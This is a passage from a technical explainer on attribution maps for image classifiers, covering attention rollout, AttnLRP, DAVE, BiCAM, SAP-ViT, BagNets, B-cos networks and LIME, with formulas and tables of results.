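An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the patch sum. This sum alone closely reproduced the full output in the small and base versions of DINOv2, but not in the large and giant versions. In the giant version, the register sum came closer. For one photograph, the giant network's patch sum had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the clean map was almost uninformative about that output. Lappe and Giese found a similar problem in the giant version without registers, where most of the class token's final content arrived through its own shortcut.

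### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

Several attribution methods try to undo token mixing by following information back through the layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the attention matrices of all L layers:

R = Ã_L Ã_(L−1) … Ã_1, with Ã_l = ½(A_l + I)

Here A_l is the average of the attention matrices in layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the shortcut. The map is the class token's row of R. If the three-patch example had two identical layers, the wall token's row would be about (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), meaning half of its content came from the head.

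Rollout ignores the value vectors, so the wall gets a share of 0.40 even though its value is 0. It also ignores the class, so the maps for "dog" and "ball" are identical. Finally, it assumes that attention and the shortcut should be weighted equally. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token's content passes mainly through the shortcut in the first half of the network, while patch tokens use the shortcut more in the second half.

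Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the matrix product class-specific:

C = Π_l (I + mean_h[(∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺])

R_l is the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to each attention weight, and ∇A_l is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that weight. The method multiplies the two element by element, keeps the positive results and averages them over the attention heads, the parallel attention computations in a layer. It therefore counts only attention weights that support the class and discards evidence against it.

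AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) passes relevance through the attention calculation itself. Where the layer multiplies attention weights by values, it gives half the relevance to each. In the example, 2.8 of the wall token's new value comes from the head, so 1.4 goes to the head's value and 1.4 to the attention weight on it. The second share continues back through the softmax by the rule

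R(s_i) = s_i (R_i − α_i Σ_j R_j)

where s_i is the score before the softmax, α_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance assigned to that weight. This lets the method credit a patch for directing attention as well as for supplying content. The equal split is a convention, though, and a different split would give a different map.

### DAVE

DAVE goes the other way and removes the effect of changing attention weights. Wróbel and colleagues write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear operation whose coefficients depend on the input. Its derivative has two parts:

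dF = L(X) + [dL(X)]X

The first part describes what the layer does to this particular input, and the second describes how that operation would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE drops the second part because it can make gradients unstable. It then computes the combined operation of all layers for 50 copies of the image, each slightly altered by flips, shifts, rotations of up to 20 degrees and random noise. After reversing the flips, shifts and rotations, it averages the results and multiplies the average by the pixel values.

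Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game on 500 grids of four photographs. The table gives the scores as percentages, and a flat map scores 25%.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| Chefer's method | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
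| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

DAVE scored highest on all four networks, although a faithful map can score poorly in this game. A second test measured the share of attribution inside an object's bounding box. On ViT-B/16, Chefer's method scored 80.8% and DAVE scored 78.6%. When Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, DAVE preserved confidence best on the two networks they plotted.

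Dropping the second part of the derivative gives the wall a score of 0 in the three-patch example, although removing the wall raises the logit by 0.54. Averaging over altered images captures some changes in attention, but rotating a photograph slightly is very different from removing a patch.

### BiCAM

BiCAM keeps negative evidence. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, give patch token j the score

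M_j = Σ_l Σ_h α_hj (v_hj · w_h)

For each layer l and attention head h, α_hj is the class token's attention weight on token j, v_hj is the token's value vector, and w_h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the class token's attention output. A token with a negative score pushes the class token in a direction that lowers the logit. BiCAM sums over the last 8 of 12 layers and uses a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more even.

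Su and Luo measured faithfulness on ImageNet by setting patches to zero, starting with either the most important or the least important. They then subtracted the area under the most-important-first curve, which is the usual deletion area, from the area under the least-important-first curve.

| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
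| Chefer's method | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM clearly beats rollout, but its lead over AGCAM, which also combines attention with gradients, is small. AGCAM did slightly better at finding the patches whose removal harms the prediction most.

Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings for localisation more than for faithfulness. On PASCAL VOC photographs, using all 12 layers raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475, and a temperature of 3 raised it to 0.490. Both changes made the maps overlap less with the objects.

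BiCAM also doesn't trace the value vectors back to the input. By the fifth layer, the first layer it includes, v_hj already contains information from other patches, but BiCAM assigns the whole score to position j. Its signed scores describe each token's contribution better than rollout does, but rollout is at least meant to trace where the token's content came from.

### SAP-ViT

In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) changed the classifier so that its logits are exact sums over final patch tokens, then trained a separate module to link those tokens to input patches. They designed the method for medical images, where doctors may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

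A small network gives each final token e_i a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights α_i that sum to 1. The logit of class c is then

ℓ_c = b_c + Σ_i α_i (W_c · e_i)

where W_c and b_c are the weights and bias of the class. This is the CAM identity with learned weights in place of 1/K. The class token remains in the network while it processes the image but plays no direct part in this sum.

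To keep the explanation short, Zhang and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the training loss:

L = L_classification + λ · (−Σ_i α_i log α_i)

With 196 tokens, the entropy is log 196 (about 5.28) if all weights are equal and log 4 (about 1.39) if four tokens share the weight equally. The penalty therefore favours logits that depend on a few tokens. Those tokens can still depend on many patches, so the network could lower the penalty by gathering evidence from the whole image into four tokens.

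Zhang and colleagues recognise that final tokens mix information, so they add what they call input-space back-mapping. After training the classifier, they freeze it and train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small random code and reconstructs it. The procedure has four steps:

1. An encoder receives a token's input embedding e_0^k and its final embedding e_N^k, and produces a context vector meant to capture what the token gained from other patches.
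2. A decoder learns to reconstruct e_N^k from this context vector and e_0^k.
3. A projection turns the encoder's average context vector into a vector p_k that can be compared with input embeddings.
4. The score linking final token k to input patch j is cos(p_k, e_0^j), the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The map adds up these scores for the final tokens with the highest α.

The training loss also includes an alignment loss, 1 − cos(p_k, e_0^k). It pulls the context vector p_k towards the token's own input patch, although the vector is supposed to represent information from elsewhere. If training reduced this loss to zero, p_k would point in the same direction as e_0^k, and the map would show the token's own patch and any patches that resemble it, regardless of where the token's evidence came from. In the three-patch example, the map would trace the wall token back to the wall instead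 of to the head that supplied its evidence.

The mapping is better evidence of similarity between embeddings than of causes, because the module never receives the attention weights or the logit, and its training never tests what happens when a patch changes. Zhang and colleagues call the result approximate and say it is not guaranteed to recover causal contributions.

The final map also omits the class-specific part of the exact sum. It selects tokens by α_i, which is the same for every class, so a scan gets the same map for glioma as for pituitary tumour. If W_c · e_i is negative, a token with a large weight could lower the predicted class's logit and still appear as evidence.

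The table gives SAP-ViT's results on four medical datasets. Each explanation score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. The last two columns show the score after retraining without one of the loss terms.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard ViT | Accuracy, SAP-ViT | Explanation score, SAP-ViT | Best other method | No entropy penalty | No alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 97.3% | 99.3% | 0.333 | 0.183 (rollout) | −0.060 | 0.087 |
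| COVID chest X-ray | 92.9% | 95.5% | 0.228 | 0.143 (rollout) | 0.039 | 0.202 |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 88.8% | 90.9% | 0.130 | 0.248 (LIME) | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Breast ultrasound | 78.0% | 87.8% | 0.171 | 0.163 (Grad-CAM) | 0.103 | 0.161 |

SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard transformer on all four datasets, so the exact sum did not reduce accuracy here. It also had the best explanation scores on three of them. LIME did much better on the pneumonia X-rays, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the evidence being too widely spread for a sparse map to capture.

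LIME, rollout and Grad-CAM explained the standard transformer rather than SAP-ViT, so these scores do not isolate the quality of the maps. SAP-ViT's advantage comes from its insertion scores. Its deletion area was not the lowest on any dataset, and on the brain scans it was 0.400, compared with 0.371 for rollout.

The entropy penalty made the larger difference in the ablations, but removing it also changes the classifier. The alignment loss affects only the mapping, so its ablation is easier to interpret. The alignment loss raised the score considerably on the brain scans, though results without it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.158). It added only 0.010 to 0.026 on the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not score maps made directly from the exact terms α_i (W_c · e_i), so it is unclear whether the mapping improves on placing each term over its token's own patch.

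### Why the input has to change

An accurate internal measurement can still give the wrong impression of which pixels matter. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each final patch token of ViT-B/16 by its similarity to the class token. The highest-scoring patch was inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for the equivalent measurement in a ResNet. Registers did not improve the ViT's result, which was 41.5% with them.

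Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, whose tokens most resembled the class token, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Hiding the lowest-scoring 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60%. They conclude that information about the object had spread into background tokens. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the share of top-scoring patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

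Intervening on tokens inside the network gives stronger evidence than reading them, but it does not identify the pixels responsible either. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) broke DINOv2's activations into many rarely active features and switched some of them off. Removing the five most active register features reduced similarity to the original representation by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for features of high-norm patch tokens. Removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47.05%, so the experiment shows that this network depends on its registers, but the content of the features hardly mattered. Varma and colleagues also used the small DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real high-norm outliers.

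SAP-ViT would allow a more direct test. Let t_k = α_k (W_c · e_k) be the exact term of final token k. Covering input patch j and running the classifier again gives the effect of that patch on every term:

E_kj = t_k(image) − t_k(image with patch j covered)

For each patch j, summing E_kj over k gives the drop in the logit when that patch is covered. Comparing E_kj with the similarity scores would show whether the mapping finds the patches that change a token's contribution or only patches that look like the token's own patch. Computing all the E_kj values takes no more runs than ordinary occlusion and, as with ordinary occlusion, the results depend on what covers the patch.

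## Networks restricted to small patches

Covering each patch in turn reveals which patches a token's contribution depends on. Designers can also limit this dependence in advance by building a network in which each cell receives information from only one small patch. The CAM identity then holds for image patches as well as for feature cells. However, the network cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image before adding it up.

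### How a BagNet works

The best-known local-evidence networks are the BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). They are named after the bag-of-features models common before deep learning, which counted small visual features in an image, ignored their positions, and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

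A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, so its receptive field grows much less. BagNet-33, the released version with the largest patches, has only five 3×3 convolutions, one at the start and one in each stage. The recursion used earlier for ResNet-50 gives the width of the receptive field after each one.

| Part of BagNet-33 | Added width | Receptive field | Jump afterwards |
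|---|---|---|---|
| First 3×3 convolution | 2×1 = 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stage 1 | 2×1 = 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Stage 2 | 2×2 = 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Stage 3 | 2×4 = 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Stage 4 | 2×8 = 16 | 33 | 8 |

Removing the 3×3 convolution from stage 4 gives BagNet-17, and also removing the one from stage 3 gives BagNet-9. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a receptive field 427 pixels wide.

BagNet-33 turns each 33×33 patch x_k into a vector of 2,048 activations, a(x_k). A linear classifier converts this vector into a score for every class, and the average over all K patches is the logit:

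z = (1/K) Σ_k [w·a(x_k) + b]

The activations depend on x_k alone, so nothing outside patch k can change its term, and two cells cannot swap the contents of their patches. Brendel and Bethge stress that both the classifier and the averaging have to be linear. With a nonlinear classifier after the averaging, the patches would interact and the logit would no longer split into one term per patch. The split applies only to logits, not to probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear.

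### Exact to the patch

BagNet-33's patches start 8 pixels apart, so a 224×224-pixel image contains 24×24 = 576 of them. Because the patches overlap, each pixel that isn't near the border belongs to between 16 and 25 of them. The map therefore has exact scores for patches but not for individual pixels.

Because the patches overlap, a patch's score can also differ from the effect of covering it. Covering one 33×33 square in the middle of the image changes pixels in 81 patches, so 81 of the 576 terms can change. The drop in the logit is the sum of all these changes. Brendel and Bethge state that if several changes to an image are more than one patch width apart, making them all at once changes the logit by the sum of their separate effects.

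Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph introduces a small version of the usual error, because each term colours a square about 8 pixels wide but its evidence may come from anywhere in a patch with 17 times that area. The error is strictly limited, since a patch covers only 2.2% of the image.

Within a patch, a BagNet is as opaque as any other deep network. If a 33 × 33 pixel patch contains an eye and some fur, its score does not show whether the network needed the eye, the fur or both, or whether either would have been enough.

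### Accuracy, speed and revealed errors

BagNet-17 reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The unmasked VGG-16 in the dead-zone experiment reached 90.4%. Recent networks are much more accurate. DINOv2's top-1 accuracy is 86.3%, almost as high as BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy. But DINOv2 was trained on far more images, so the restriction to patches does not explain the whole gap.

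BagNets are slow for their size. They process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they downsample their feature maps less. The final feature map has 576 cells in BagNet-33 and 49 in ResNet-50.

To see what the network had learned, Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches with the highest scores for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs often hold up the fish. An ordinary heatmap could also highlight the fingers, but the feature-map cell at that position might have drawn its evidence from the fish. In a BagNet, the patch's score must have come from the fingers and the few pixels around them.

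Other classes had similar shortcuts. Text counted as evidence for a book jacket, even on T-shirts and websites, and typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. One photograph of a cleaver was misclassified as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some cucumber slices looked like apples.

A heatmap makes the sizes of the patch scores look more important than they are. Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. At the best thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy evidently depends more on how many patches favour a class than on how strongly each one does.

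### PatchNet averages probabilities

Two years before BagNets, Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017), in *PatchNet*, built a local-evidence classifier for two classes. They objected that a network with access to the whole image needs to find only one sign of a disease, whereas a doctor may want to see them all. PatchNet cuts the image into small patches and runs the same small convolutional network on each, so the location of the evidence is guaranteed. It then converts each patch's score into a probability before averaging:

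P = (1/K) Σ_k σ(s(x_k)), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose three patches have scores of 6, −1 and −1 for "malignant". A BagNet averages the scores first and gets 1.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. PatchNet first converts each score to a probability, then averages 0.998, 0.269 and 0.269 to get 0.51. The terms of its map add up to the probability itself, but no patch can contribute more than 1/K, where K is the number of patches. A confident prediction therefore requires agreement from most of the image. This pushes the network to find evidence everywhere and makes it poorly suited to a disease that shows in one tiny spot.

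Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained PatchNet with 21×21 patches on photographs of skin lesions from a 2017 melanoma challenge. It classified 75.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 74.2% for VGG-11 and 60.4% for a network built for CAM. All three scored below the 80.5% that always answering "benign" would have achieved, since 483 of the 600 test images were benign. Training used equal numbers of each class, so it did not favor that answer.

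PatchNet's maps agreed better than those of Grad-CAM or CAM with features that experts had marked as signs of melanoma. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, PatchNet scored 0.788, Grad-CAM 0.725 and CAM 0.667. Grad-CAM also highlighted bandages as evidence of malignancy. The network it explained may have used the bandages, in which case the highlighting was accurate.

### Small lesions in retinal photographs

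Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, first appears as scattered lesions that are often only a few pixels wide. This suits a network that adds up evidence from small patches. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, adapted BagNet-33 to the task in two ways. First, they applied the linear classifier to each cell before averaging, which leaves the logits unchanged but produces the complete map in one run. Second, they added a penalty on the map to the training loss:

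L = L_classification + λ Σ |A_k,c|

Here A_k,c is the score of patch k for class c. The penalty pushes most scores towards zero, so fewer patches contribute to a prediction.

The training and test data for the networks were 45,923 photographs from a Kaggle competition, resized to 512×512 pixels. The task was to detect disease serious enough for a referral. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images, and the last column gives the share of positively scored patches that contained a lesion.

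| Network | Accuracy | Diseased eyes detected | Positive patches with a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 81.0% | not measured |
| BagNet-33 | 93.6% | 77.9% | 21.9% |
| Sparse BagNet-33 | 92.8% | 75.0% | 79.1% |

When an ordinary network's map highlights an area without a lesion, either the map or the network could be wrong. A BagNet's map is exact to the patch, so the 21.9% means that before the penalty, most of the network's positive evidence did come from patches with no marked lesion. The sparse network's 79.1% may be too low, because when the ophthalmologist looked again at its apparent mistakes, almost all of them probably contained a lesion missed in the first inspection.

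The penalty hurt performance when the task was to assign one of five grades. The sparse network never recognised the second most severe grade, labelling 95% of those cases as moderate, and recognised only 22% of the most severe cases. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the lesions in these grades are too large for the architecture. But the ordinary BagNet, with the same 33-pixel patches, recognised 52% and 43% of these cases respectively, so patch size cannot be the main reason. The two grades made up only 3% and 1% of the images, and the penalty on every non-zero score may have outweighed the benefit of learning such rare classes.

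### Tests with ophthalmologists

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested the sparse BagNet on early disease, where lesions are smallest. The model's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for ResNet-50. Three ophthalmologists marked lesions in 65 images, and about 95% of the regions that the sparse BagNet rated highest contained one, compared with 65.6% for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation is a weak baseline for judging maps because its output barely changes when the later layers of a network are randomized. On five other datasets with marked lesions, the sparse BagNet's precision ranged from 65.6% to 96.5%.

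Six ophthalmologists then judged sets of 60 difficult images under three conditions.

| Help provided | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Network's prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and up to 12 highlighted patches | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted patches added 2.8 percentage points overall and 11.6 for mild disease, but neither difference from the prediction alone was statistically significant. The saving of about four seconds per image was significant. Three of the six readers had also co-written the study, and the images included an unusually high share of the network's errors.

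### Prototypes with a fixed size

The same group used BagNets to address a mismatch in prototype networks between the image crops shown as explanations and the regions that the feature vectors depend on. Proto-BagNets keep ProtoPNet's comparison between feature vectors and prototypes but take the vectors from BagNet-33, so each comparison is between one 33×33 patch of the new image and one of a training image. For each prototype, the network averages the similarity scores of the five best-matching patches.

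Djoumessi and colleagues tested Proto-BagNet on detecting drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, in cross-sectional retinal scans. On 498 test scans, its accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 99.4% for ResNet-50, 98.8% for a plain BagNet and 99.8% for ProtoPNet. Proto-BagNet misclassified about 16 scans and ProtoPNet about one. On 40 scans that an ophthalmologist had annotated, 84% of the patches that best matched the disease prototypes contained drusen.

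A removal test gave the results expected from the network's design. Masking everything except the best-matching patches barely changed how well the network separated healthy from diseased scans (from 0.9916 to 0.9918 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1). When the patches that matched disease prototypes were masked too, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average.

The guarantee depends on drawing the correct box. ProtoPNet's standard method drew boxes around almost the entire retina, even for Proto-BagNet. Each piece of the network's evidence was local, but the pieces were spread over several places and the box had to contain them all.

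### Adding context back

Some diseases produce lesions larger than a 33-pixel patch. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) placed self-attention layers between the convolutional features and the class scores. They compared the resulting model on retinopathy and on age-related macular degeneration, which has larger lesions.

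| Network | Accuracy, retinopathy grade | Accuracy, macular degeneration stage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 with attention | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 86.0% | 76.8% |

For retinopathy, small patches cost nothing. For macular degeneration they cost 3.7 percentage points, and attention recovered 2.3 of them.

The hybrid still computes its logits as an average over cells, but attention lets each cell draw on other cells in a 10×10 window. With cells 8 pixels apart, the window is 9×8 + 33 = 105 pixels across, about ten times the area of one patch, and a second branch at half the resolution reaches further. A cell's score therefore no longer depends only on the 33×33 patch beneath it. Djoumessi and colleagues nevertheless describe the hybrid's maps as faithful, and the hybrid built on BagNet located retinal lesions more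 precisely than BagNet alone.

*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) drops the restriction on patches. The method takes an ordinary ResNet-50 or VGG-16 and computes class scores for each cell of the feature map before averaging. For ResNet-50, this is the CAM identity. The reordering leaves accuracy on retinal photographs unchanged at 89.9% and gives the network an explicit map that training can make sparse. But each cell keeps its wide receptive field, so the map shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the class score, but not how much each pixel does.

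### Comparing faces by patches

Face verification asks whether two photographs show the same person. Most systems turn each face into one vector and compare the two vectors. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, built RRFNet, which cuts each 112×112 face into patches first, runs a ResNet on every patch separately and averages the resulting vectors. If f_i are the patch vectors of face A and g_j those of face B, the similarity of the two faces is

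sim(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i·g_j / (‖Σ_i f_i‖ ‖Σ_j g_j‖)

RRFNet cuts the patches out before any processing, so each vector depends only on its own patch. The similarity between two faces is an exact sum over pairs of patches, with 33×33 = 1,089 pairs for patches of 28×28 pixels. However, each term is divided by the lengths of the two faces' average vectors, which depend on every patch. Covering one patch therefore rescales the terms of all pairs, including those that do not involve that patch. In a BagNet, the terms of distant patches would stay the same.

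A heatmap on face A doesn't show which patches of face B it was matched with, because each patch's score combines its matches with every patch of face B. In pairs of photographs of the same person, a patch's best match was at the same position in only 20% of cases on a dataset that mixes frontal and profile views, and in about 50% on a dataset of frontal views.

RRFNet, which uses only patches of the face, was about as accurate as ArcFace, a standard system that uses the whole face. Averaged over seven datasets, RRFNet reached 95.07% with 28×28 patches and 95.46% with five 56×56 patches, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace. BagNet-33 reached 92.75% even though its patches are larger than 28×28, so its weaker result cannot come from patch size alone. RRFNet runs a deep network with ordinary 3×3 convolutions on each patch, which may extract more from the same pixels, but with 28×28 patches it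 took about five times as long to train as ArcFace. The 56×56 patches also restrict the network less, since each covers a quarter of the face image.

Ozturk and colleagues report better deletion and insertion scores for RRFNet's maps than for maps from methods applied to ArcFace. The maps come from different networks, so the scores do not show that RRFNet's maps are more faithful.

### Aligned channels do not guarantee location

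FA-CNN makes feature maps easier to read without restricting them to patches. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, assign each channel of its last feature map to one class. Each class has R channels, and its score is their average over all cells, so the classification head has no learned weights.

Averaging a class's channels cell by cell provably gives its exact Grad-CAM map, apart from a constant factor. The gradient of the class's score is the same positive number for all of its channels and zero for the others, so Grad-CAM gives the class's channels equal weight and the others none. One run of the network therefore provides the maps for every class. The maps are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class.

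A second change is meant to keep each channel's meaning stable through the network. Layer L computes

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_(L−1) + (1/L) tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

where F is the layer's convolutional block. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each layer can move a value only slightly. After suitable rescaling and pooling, no value changes by more than 1/N between neighbouring layers of an N-layer network.

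This limits how much a value changes in one layer, but the change can still come from neighbouring cells, which F reads, and 24 small changes can add up to the entire final value. With one 3×3 convolution per layer and the pooling steps that FA-CNN uses, the receptive field would be at least 116 pixels wide, while the CIFAR images in the experiments are 32 pixels wide. The link between channels and classes is exact at the end of the network and encouraged before that, but nothing guarantees that a cell's value reflects the pixels at its position.

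The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. FA-CNN reached 81.78% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 83.44% for the best ResNet that Farvardin and Chapman trained. In a pixel-removal test, RISE and occlusion did better than FA-CNN's own maps when only a small share of the pixels was removed.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks keep a global receptive field and still provide a map that sums exactly to the logit. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of a neural network, which normally multiplies its input x by a weight vector w. A B-cos unit rescales w to length 1 and computes

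B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output shrinks quickly as the input turns away from the weights. The same output can be written as a weighted sum of the input:

B-cos(x; w) = w̃(x)·x, with w̃(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) w

For a given image, every cosine in the network is a known number, so each layer is an ordinary matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives one matrix W(x) for the whole network, and the logits are exactly W(x)x. A pixel's contribution to a class logit is the sum, over the colour channels, of each colour value times its entry in the class's row of W(x). This gives a contribution for every input pixel directly, without enlarging a small feature map.

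A single unit with two input pixels, B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8) shows what kind of exactness this is.

| Input | Cosine | Weights w̃(x) | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 and 3.2 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | (0.36, 0.48) | 1.08 and 0 | 1.08 |

In both rows the contributions sum to the output. But setting the second pixel to 0 lowers the output by 3.92, which is more than that pixel's contribution of 3.2. The other 0.72 comes from the first pixel, whose contribution falls from 1.8 to 1.08 because its weight depends on the angle of the whole input. The network recomputes the weights for every image, so the contributions always sum exactly to the output, but they do not predict how the output changes when the image changes.

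B-cos maps avoid the swap because multiplying the matrices traces content back to the correct pixels even when two cells carry each other's patches. Interactions between pixels are harder to attribute. The product x1·x2 can be credited entirely to the first pixel with a weight of x2, entirely to the second with a weight of x1, or half to each, and in all three cases the contributions sum exactly to the product. The layers of a B-cos network determine which division its map uses, but an exact sum does not make that division the right one.

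Exactness is not unique to this design either. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but that their weights for a given image are generally not interpretable in the same way. *B-cos LM* (2025) notes that the sum is complete only because the layers have no bias terms. The design is distinctive in how training shapes the weights. A unit's output cannot exceed ‖x‖ and reaches it only when the weights point in the same direction as the input, so training for large logits pushes the weights to resemble patterns typical of the class.

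On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was slightly more accurate than the original (69.6% against 69.0%), while those of three other networks were 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate. Longer training closed the gap for one of the three. Training and prediction took up to 60% longer. On 3×3 grids of photographs, the built-in maps placed almost all positive attribution in the correct photograph and outperformed every post-hoc method that Böhle and colleagues tried. This test measures location only to the nearest ninth of the image and does not measure how much the weights applied to one photograph depend on the other eight. Böhle and colleagues also used the maps to find several units that respond to watermarks.

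### Tasks that depend on arrangement

BagNets average over patches, so their logits do not depend on how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image with five unconnected wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Some tasks are impossible for such a network. Suppose an image contains two marks, too far apart to share a patch, and each is red or blue. The class is "same" if the colours match. Let r1 and b1 be the contributions of a red and a blue mark in the first position, and r2 and b2 those in the second, and let the network answer "same" when the total exceeds a threshold t. It needs

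r1 + r2 > t and b1 + b2 > t, but r1 + b2 ≤ t and b1 + r2 ≤ t

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four patch scores sum to more than 2t, but adding the last two shows that the same scores sum to at most 2t. No patch scores can therefore satisfy all four conditions, however deep the network that computes them. A B-cos network does not have this limit, because its weights can depend on both marks.

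Brendel and Bethge accept that such tasks exist but argue that ImageNet is not one of them, because local features are enough to classify most of its photographs. They also present evidence that ordinary networks such as VGG-16 rely heavily on similar features. Photographs usually contain many clues to the same answer. A network that cannot detect whether wheels are attached to a frame can still recognise most bicycles, since loose wheels are rare. The results on faces and early retinopathy also show that small patches can be enough for a task that seems to need the whole image.

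The same argument suggests that a patch-based network that recognizes a cat by its fur and eyes will fail on line drawings, which contain little of that detail. Brendel and Bethge expect ordinary networks trained on photographs to fail there too, and they call for new tasks that local statistics cannot solve. BagNets with different patch sizes could help to identify such tasks, because each one's accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy achievable with features of that size. It is only a lower bound, since RRFNet outperforms BagNet-33 on faces.

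To capture long-range relations, a designer can enlarge the patches or, as Brendel and Bethge suggest, put a network on top of the local features to model the relations between them. With larger patches, the logit is still an exact sum over patches, but the sum is less informative. When a patch is as large as the image, the map consists of a single number, the logit. Adding a network keeps the features local but gives up the exact sum.

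## Surrogate models fitted to a network's predictions

When engineers need to explain a classifier that they cannot replace with a BagNet or a B-cos network, they can fit a simpler surrogate model to its predictions and explain the surrogate instead. Even if the explanation is exact for the surrogate, its value depends on how closely the surrogate follows the classifier.

Surrogate models can be local in two senses. LIME fits a new linear model for every image, and each model is local because it covers only that image and altered versions of it. A BagNet surrogate covers all images and is local because each of its terms depends on one small patch. A LIME coefficient reflects everything the network does with a region, including combining it with distant pixels, which a BagNet term cannot capture.

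### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For an image x, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_z π_x(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the image x, f(z) is the network's probability for the class, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which regions are visible in z. The weight π_x(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω penalises complexity in the surrogate, for example by limiting the number of non-zero coefficients.

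Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default software for images:

1. Divide the image into d segments of similar colour. Their ImageNet photographs had about 60 on average.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each one, hide every segment with probability ½ by filling it with its own mean colour.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give a copy with s hidden segments the weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) and ν = 0.25.
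5. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients, and highlight the five segments with the highest positive coefficients.

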